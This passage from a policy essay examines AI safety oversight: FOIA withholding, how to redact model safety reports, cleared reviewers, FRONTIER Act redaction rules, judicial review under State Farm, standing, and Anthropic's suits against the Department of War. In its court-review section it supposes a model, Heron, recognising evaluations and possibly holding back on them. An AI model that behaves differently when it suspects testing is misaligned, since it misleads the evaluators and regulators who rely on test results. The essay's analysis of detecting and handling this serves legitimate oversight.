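The grounds for withholding the framework look weaker. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark unless he was talking about something else or officials classified the text later. The other statute, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, exempts threat information and defensive measures that companies share with the government. Terms that the government wrote for companies do not obviously fall into either category. The exemption for internal deliberation normally protects advice given before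 a decision, not a finished policy that officials have shown to outsiders.

Much of the framework has already leaked. According to press reports cited in the memorandum, the government keeps a model in a high-security environment for up to 30 days, logs everyone who uses it, and restricts access by the company's own employees. None of these details would help anyone attack a water plant. If other passages would, the government could redact them and release the rest.

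Agencies usually have to release the parts of a record that they can separate from the secret parts. The government says it cannot separate anything here, and it may not have to try. A 2026 ruling summarised by FOIA Advisor repeated one court's view that this duty does not apply to records an agency properly withholds under another statute. That case involved the export-control law, so the exception could also protect future directives like the one that stopped Fable 5.

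Bot Mutiny had found no court decision on the government's reasons by November 6. Even if Protect Democracy wins, a freedom-of-information request is a poor way to get evidence for a comment. The refusal took 84 days, so a 60-day comment period that opened on the day of the request would have closed more than three weeks before it. The agency would have to publish its evidence when it opened the comment period.

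### One safety report, part by part

Imagine that government testers ask Heron 200 times to write working attack code for a water plant. With its safeguards off, it succeeds 46 times. With them on, it succeeds three times, and the agency proposes to approve it. The safety report could be divided like this:

| Part of the report | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers and languages tested, number of attempts, success rates | Publish | Little use to an attacker or competitor |
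| Assumptions about the outside world, such as how fast utilities repair flaws | Publish | Outsiders may know better than the agency |
| Design of the safeguards | Summarise | Valuable to competitors and to attackers |
| Training data and methods | Summarise | Mostly a commercial secret |
| Test questions still in use | Show to cleared reviewers | Developers could train models to pass them |
| Prompts that defeat the safeguards | Show to cleared reviewers | Dangerous until the developer fixes the weakness |
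| The attack code itself | Withhold, except from testers and the software's maker | Dangerous until utilities repair the flaw |

Commenters could make some serious criticisms from the published parts alone. A statistician could point out that three successes in 200 attempts is a rate of 1.5%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 4.3%. She could add that attackers don't stop after one try, and that if each attempt has an independent 1.5% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has about a 78% chance of getting working code at least once. The laboratory that worries about other languages could see that the testers used only English. The manager of the small water utility could correct the assumption about repairs.

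None of the commenters could tell whether the test was sound. If the simulated plant was much harder to attack than a real one, the success rates would be misleadingly low, and only someone who had seen the test questions and the attack code would know.

The agency should also give each redaction an end date where it can. It could publish test questions when it stops using them, and prompts that exploit a weakness once the developer has fixed it in every version still in use. Training methods might stay secret until the developer retires Heron, or longer if the next model depends on them. Instructions for making a biological weapon should stay redacted permanently.

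### Summaries and cleared reviewers

The usefulness of a summary depends on who writes it. Heron's developer might write that its safeguards "substantially reduce" the risk, which is true of the fall from 46 successes to three but would also be true of a fall to 20. American criminal courts face a similar problem when the government wants to replace classified evidence with a summary. The judge must find that the summary leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make his defence. An AI agency could similarly ask whether a summary leaves commenters with substantially the same ability to criticise the decision. A summary of the success rates would probably meet that standard, but a summary of the test questions probably would not, so somebody outside the agency would need to see the original questions.

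Some agencies already give outsiders restricted access to confidential information. When the Federal Communications Commission reviews a merger, outside lawyers and consultants can read the companies' confidential files if they sign a promise not to share them, even with their own clients. These protective orders work well for commercial secrets because a lawyer who breaks one can lose his career. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets stricter conditions for security details. Outsiders who want to contest a licence can request this information, but they must show why they need it and, for the most sensitive kind, pass a background check.

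A protective order would be enough to let a competitor's outside expert examine Heron's training methods. Cleared reviewers would have to examine the attack prompts on secure computers, because punishing a leak would not make the prompts secret again.

Cleared review also has drawbacks. Background checks take time, so the agency would have to clear a pool of reviewers before any application arrived. If it chose them all, it could leave out its critics. Universities, utilities and public interest groups could each nominate some instead, with the agency refusing nominees only on security grounds. The parent who worries about Heron would still have to trust people who could not tell her what they had read. The agency could at least publish how many objections the reviewers raised, how serious they were, and how many it rejected.

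### Redaction under the FRONTIER Act

The bill would make developers publish their risk assessments and the results, but it lets them decide what to redact. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, they may redact a report to protect their trade secrets, cybersecurity or "risk-prevention mechanisms", to protect public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction, keep the redacted text for at least five years, and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

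Requiring reasons for redactions is a good start, and the unredacted copy lets someone in government notice an abuse. But "risk-prevention mechanisms" could cover almost everything about how well Heron's safeguards work, which is what commenters most need to know. The Under Secretary may set standards for the justifications but does not have to. The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke the rules, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, but outsiders have no way to request the release of a redacted passage. Congress could let anyone challenge a redaction and require the Under Secretary to rule within, say, 14 days.

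The drafting is also inconsistent about the yearly audits. One provision entitles the Under Secretary to the unredacted version of anything a developer publishes with redactions, but another gives her access only to a redacted audit report. A developer with an embarrassing audit would rely on the second provision to withhold the full report.

The bill handles expert access better. Auditors and verifiers can both see unredacted material. A developer may require auditors to read it on the premises and forbid them to take notes, but it may place only "narrowly tailored" restrictions on verifiers, who must report anything that limited their work. Both work under contract to the developer, however, and the bill gives no similar access to a reviewer who represents the public. A developer that deploys a model confidentially for security reasons can delay its public report until the first ordinary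 release, as long as the Under Secretary gets a copy. That makes sense for a small defensive programme, but the public would get no report on a model that stayed with selected partners for a year.

### Testing whether redacted records are enough

An experiment could measure how much an agency's redactions reduce commenters' ability to find errors in a safety report. Government testers would take 20 reports on retired models and plant five errors in each, such as an untested language, a miscounted success rate or an unrealistic simulation. Three groups of equally qualified experts would then look for the errors. One group would see only the agency's conclusions, another would see the redacted reports, and the third, with clearances, would see the full versions.

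If the experts with full reports found 75 of the 100 errors and those with redacted reports found 60, the public could do most of the reviewing, and the agency could keep its pool of cleared reviewers small. If those with redacted reports found only 15, a public comment period on Heron's test results would be mostly symbolic, and the money would be better spent on cleared reviewers. The kinds of error would matter too. If commenters caught nearly every bad assumption about the outside world but almost none of the flawed simulations, the agency should ask the public about the assumptions and the cleared reviewers about the simulations.

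Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so the researchers should also count real errors that the testers had missed. They should also measure the danger of publishing. Skilled hackers could try to rebuild each attack in a closed laboratory, half of them with the redacted report and half without it. The agency could publish more if the report saved them no time, but a report that cut the work from three weeks to two days would reveal too much even with its redactions.

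## Court challenges to approvals and refusals

A judge can read the parts of Heron's file that commenters never see, because the government can show her secret evidence in private. In arbitrary-and-capricious review, she examines the agency's reasons. She doesn't rerun the tests or decide whether she would have released the model herself.

### Four ways to fail

The usual list of errors comes from *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court case about car safety. The Transportation Department had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, then dropped the requirement because carmakers planned to install belts that people could easily detach. The Court sent the decision back, mainly because the department had never considered requiring airbags alone.

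Under *State Farm*, a decision is unlawful if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. It is also unlawful if the agency's explanation runs counter to the evidence, or is too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of opinion.

Suppose the agency approves Heron based on its water-plant result of three successes in 200 attempts with the safeguards on. A researcher then finds that in 60 of those attempts Heron's written reasoning mentioned that this was probably a test, and that all three successes came from the other 140. Heron may have held back when it recognised the test, in which case the 1.5% success rate would understate the rate in real use. But the pattern could also be chance, since all three successes would fall among those 140 about a third of the time even if recognition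 made no difference.

Models could already tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use in 2025. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that the best model, given one of each, would rank them correctly about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

The agency's most likely mistake would be to say nothing about the 60 attempts. A court would probably call that a failure to consider an important aspect of the problem, especially if the researcher had raised the attempts in a comment. If the agency wrote that Heron showed no sign of recognising tests, its explanation would contradict its own transcripts. If staff knew about the problem but didn't repeat the tests because a Chinese competitor might catch up, they would have relied on an improper factor, unless the statute let them consider competition.

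Courts seldom rule against an agency for implausibility alone, but they do when it draws distinctions that don't fit its own reasons. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment describes a D.C. Circuit decision against the Federal Maritime Commission, whose rule on who could be charged for shipping delays did not match its stated rationale. The AI agency would have the same problem if it approved Heron at 1.5% and refused a rival model at 1.4% without explaining the difference.

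A court may also object to the test itself. In 1972 a federal appeals court suspended an earlier version of the airbag requirement because the car-safety statute required objective tests, and the department had described the crash-test dummy too loosely for different laboratories to get the same results. If Congress also required objective tests for AI, a developer could challenge any test whose result depends on whether the model detects that it is being tested.

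To survive review, the agency should report how often Heron seemed to recognise the test and give separate success rates for those attempts. It should also repeat the test with requests that look like real customers' work and report how much the results changed. If some doubt remains, the agency can assume a success rate near the top of the plausible range, about 4.3%, rather than prove that 1.5% is right, and explain why monitoring and the power to suspend Heron make the higher rate acceptable.

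### How closely judges look

In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court paused a plan to limit pollution that drifts between states. The Environmental Protection Agency had designed the plan for 23 states, but other court rulings had removed about half of them. The Court held 5–4 that the agency had probably failed to explain why the same limits made sense for fewer states. The dissenters argued that nobody had clearly raised this objection during the comment period.

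The Court was much more lenient in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), decided the same month as *State Farm*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would leak nothing. The Court upheld this, saying that judges must generally be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The commission had discussed the uncertainty and made cautious assumptions elsewhere. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Court unanimously upheld looser limits on media ownership. The data on their effects were thin, but the APA does not require agencies to commission their own studies.

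These cases are mostly consistent. Judges insist that an agency address a question but give it leeway in how it answers. An agency that admits it can't fully measure test recognition, and explains why it accepts the risk, can rely on *Baltimore Gas*. One that ignores the problem risks losing in court, as the EPA did in *Ohio*. The justices in *Ohio* split over whether commenters had raised the question at all, so a cautious agency will answer even objections that were only hinted at. A new AI agency with few experts of its own would also have a weaker claim to deference than the nuclear commission had.

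### Whether the agency had the power to act

A court can strike down even a well-reasoned decision if the agency lacked the authority to make it. *West Virginia v. EPA*, the leading case on the major questions doctrine, concerned a plan to make coal plants reduce output or subsidise cleaner power. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency choose the "best system of emission reduction", but the Supreme Court held that this phrase did not allow the agency to restructure the energy market. An AI agency that tried to license frontier models under a general power over product safety or technical standards would face the same objection.

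*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) made old statutes even less useful. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but they must now decide for themselves what the statute means. Mark and Scher note that judges may still give weight to an agency's reading if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. A new agency would have no record of consistency.

Mark and Scher also doubt that the Defense Production Act could support an approval requirement. The Act lets the president prioritise defence orders over private contracts and allocate materials for national defence, so its purpose is to secure supplies, not to keep a product off the market.

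An approval requirement therefore probably needs a new statute. The statute should also define what counts as a new model, because a court would otherwise decide that question without deferring to the agency. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still leave some judgments to an agency. If the statute told the agency to decide whether a risk was "acceptable", judges would set the outer limits of that word and review the agency's reasons for decisions within those limits.

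### Who can sue

| Who sues | Standing | When | What a win brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer refused a licence | Clear | After the refusal | Usually a new decision, not a licence |
| Rival of an approved developer | Likely, if it loses business and the statute protects interests like its own | After the approval | Approval set aside, or sent back for better reasons |
| Member of the public opposing an approval | Difficult | After the approval | The same as for a rival |
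| Anyone complaining of delay | Clear for the applicant, difficult for others | Once the delay is unreasonable | An order to decide |

To have standing, the right to bring a case, a person must show a real injury that the agency's action caused and a court could remedy. The general deadline for suing a federal agency is six years from the injury, but many statutes set a much shorter one.

A developer whose application is refused has standing to sue but may find it hard to win. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), a company complained that the Food and Drug Administration had changed its requirements for flavoured e-cigarettes after the company applied. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument, but sent a narrower question back to the lower court about whether another mistake by the agency had mattered. A developer that wins does not get a licence, because its application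 goes back to the agency, which can refuse it again for better reasons.

An AI developer's rivals have money and expertise, and when they challenge the approval of its model, they can supply evidence that officials missed. Navistar's competitors did this when they persuaded a court to overturn the diesel-engine rule. Rivals also have a reason to sue over a trivial mistake, since they benefit from every month that the model is off the market.

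The parent who fears Heron would have the most difficulty showing standing to sue. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed a challenge to looser rules for an abortion drug because the doctors who sued neither prescribed nor used it. A small risk of future injury is sometimes enough for standing. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let an environmental group challenge a decision on an ozone-destroying pesticide that gave each person about a 1 in 200,000 lifetime chance of developing skin cancer as a result. The group had nearly 500,000 members, so the decision would probably cause skin cancer in two or more of them. The Supreme Court has since been sceptical of standing based on statistics.

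That method works badly for rare disasters. In the earlier example of an engineered epidemic, releasing Heron had an expected death toll of 1,000. Spread over the world's population, that gives each person about a 1 in 8 million chance of dying. A group with 500,000 members could expect 0.06 deaths among them. A right to comment on Heron would help a little, because courts relax some requirements for people whom an agency denied a procedural right. Those people would still need a concrete interest of their own. A water utility that had to buy new defences might do better, though the Court has refused to count money spent guarding against speculative harm.

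Court review would protect developers much better than the public. An agency that worried mainly about lawsuits would have a reason to approve doubtful models, particularly if no rival was likely to sue.

The APA lets a court compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed". In 1991 a maker of generic drugs showed the D.C. Circuit that the Food and Drug Administration had missed a 180-day deadline on its applications. The court still refused to order a decision, because moving one company to the front of the queue would only push the others back. A court could refuse to help a frontier developer waiting behind its competitors for the same reason.

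### When a ruling comes too late

If the agency loses, the court can vacate its decision or send it back for correction while leaving it in force, which lawyers call remand without vacatur. Courts weigh the seriousness of the mistake against the disruption that vacatur would cause. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites a case in which an appeals court left an agency's decision in place because vacatur could have caused regional blackouts. If hospitals depended on Heron and the agency's only mistake was forgetting to answer one comment, a judge might leave the approval in force for a few months.

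If a court vacates the approval of a model sold as an online service, the developer has to turn the model off. With open weights, the court can order the developer to stop publishing them, but people who have already downloaded the files are not parties to the case, did nothing unlawful, and can keep copying them. A challenger who wins a year later gets a ruling that the agency was wrong but cannot get the model withdrawn from circulation.

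Nobody can undo the release of open weights, so a useful court ruling would have to come before the weights are published. The APA lets courts postpone an agency's action while they review it, but a challenger needs time to ask. Congress could provide that time by delaying every approval of open weights for 30 days after the agency publishes its reasons. The wait would be short for an irreversible release, though it would achieve little if nobody affected had standing to sue.

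### How often agencies lose

Agencies win most court challenges. David Zaring's *Reasonable Agencies* (2010) compared studies of court review and found that judges upheld agencies about 70% of the time, whatever legal test they said they were using. But the rate can change sharply. New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity found that agencies under the first Trump administration lost or backed down in more than three-quarters of about 250 suits over their policies.

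The outcome of a court challenge also depends on the judges who hear it. *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (2008), by Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein, studied appeals court rulings on the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Labor Relations Board. Democratic appointees voted to uphold 72% of the agencies' liberal decisions and 55% of their conservative ones, while Republican appointees voted to uphold 58% of the liberal decisions and 72% of the conservative ones. Approving or refusing Heron isn't yet clearly a liberal or a conservative decision, but it could quickly come to be seen as one or the other.

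An agency's loss in court doesn't always change the outcome. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott, in *To the Chevron Station* (1990), followed cases that courts had sent back to agencies and found that the challengers eventually got major changes in about 40% of them.

Fear of being sued probably affects more agency decisions than lawsuits do. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argue in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that after several defeats in court, the federal car-safety agency largely stopped writing ambitious standards and turned to recalls, which judges were more willing to uphold. Connor Raso, in *Agency Avoidance of Rulemaking Procedures* (2015), found that agencies skipped required procedures more often when a lawsuit was unlikely. So the threat of a lawsuit makes agencies follow procedure, but it can also push them towards the actions that are easiest to defend. An AI agency might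 rely on emergency orders instead of general safety standards, which would leave the public with nothing to comment on.

### Anthropic's two lawsuits

The fullest recent example of court review in AI is Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. Officials were excluding a supplier from the government's own purchases rather than refusing a licence. The judges still asked about the officials' authority and reasons, much as they would when reviewing a refused licence.

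In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with the company.

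The formal designation came on March 3 under two statutes. Only one sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, so on March 9 Anthropic sued both there and in a federal district court in California. Judge Rita Lin of the California court suspended the government's actions on March 26, and the government appealed her order to the Ninth Circuit, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026).

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors. The designation failed because the law Hegseth used covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this to mean covert acts, not an open disagreement about contract terms. The law also requires the Secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth asserted this in boilerplate in his notices, but nothing in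 the record discussed any alternative.

The reasons also failed the *State Farm* test. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, written one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The official negotiating the contract wrote it, although the department's regulations assign the risk assessment to an intelligence official. The negotiator first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. A week later he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from future updates. The day after the designation became final, he had emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext and that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech.

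The judge also refused to leave the designation in force while the department corrected it. The mistakes were substantive, and after five months under her earlier order the government could not point to any harm. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. His organisation, the America First Policy Institute, supports the government's position.

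On April 8, the D.C. Circuit instead declined to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in an active military conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But it sped up the case because Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

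On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" the company might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The decision depended heavily on the wording of the statute, which covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion through deception. She warned that on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions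 that the department finds unreasonable becomes a supply chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade group, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and full appeals courts rehear very few cases. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

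The two rulings interpret different laws, so they don't formally conflict, but they show how much an AI statute's definitions will matter. If Congress let an agency restrict a model whenever its developer might "manipulate" it, officials could punish a company for its contract terms. A definition based on what the model can do would be harder to abuse.

### Deadlines, a single court and narrower review

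Congress could make lawsuits faster by setting a filing deadline and designating a single court, two common methods that the law behind the D.C. Circuit case already uses. Under that law, a company must seek review in that court within 60 days of notice of its exclusion (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed within a week, but the expedited case still took 200 days. At the hearing, the judges asked how they could give a static ruling on a technology whose abilities and risks were changing so quickly, according to Lawfare's *Anthropic v. Hegseth and DOD at the D.C. Circuit*.

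A deadline for the court to rule is therefore more useful than a deadline for suing. Courts can move quickly when they have to. In January 2025 the Supreme Court ruled on the law banning TikTok a week after hearing the case, because the ban was about to take effect. Congress could ask the court to rule on a refusal within 60 days, which would also help if judges treated the approval requirement as a prior restraint on speech. Judges would have less time to understand the evidence, so the agency's record would have to be clear.

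Sending every case to one court prevents contradictory rulings and lets its judges learn the subject. This works only if the requirement to use that court covers every law that officials might use. Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to bring cases in two courts. The disadvantage is that appeals courts normally work from the agency's written record. Lin could look beyond that record to the "very close" email, though she said she would have found pretext without the email.

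Narrowing what judges may review is riskier. The statute in the California case bars court review of certain actions when officials limit disclosure of their decision. Lawfare argued that the bar might protect only the decision to keep information secret, and that Anthropic had several ways around it anyway. Such a rule gives officials a reason to be secretive. A milder limit would confine challengers to issues already raised with the agency, as long as the agency had published enough evidence for people to raise them. Staff would not have to anticipate every possible objection, and judges could still identify when the agency's stated reason was a pretext.

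### Finding out whether review helps

The existing studies count how often agencies lose and whether they later change their decisions. They don't show whether the new decisions are better.

Researchers could test whether court review improves agency approvals, because the D.C. Circuit assigns judges to cases largely at random and some judges are stricter than others. They could collect several hundred approvals of drugs, vehicles, pesticides and reactors, compare those reviewed by strict judges with those reviewed by lenient ones, and follow the products for five years. If strict judges led to fewer recalls and injuries, review would be improving decisions. If agencies mostly reissued the same approvals a year later with longer explanations, review would only be slowing the agencies down.

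Court review can also affect agencies that never get sued. An AI agency could study this effect by sending a random 20 of its next 40 draft decisions to a panel of retired judges, who would apply the *State Farm* test before the agency issued them. Engineers who did not know which drafts the judges had seen would then check all 40 decisions for serious mistakes, such as ignoring signs that a model had recognised it was being tested. If they found mistakes in eight of the unreviewed decisions and two of the reviewed ones, a three-week delay for review would be easy to defend. If they found mistakes in eight decisions in each group, the review would have delayed decisions without making them any less likely to contain serious mistakes.
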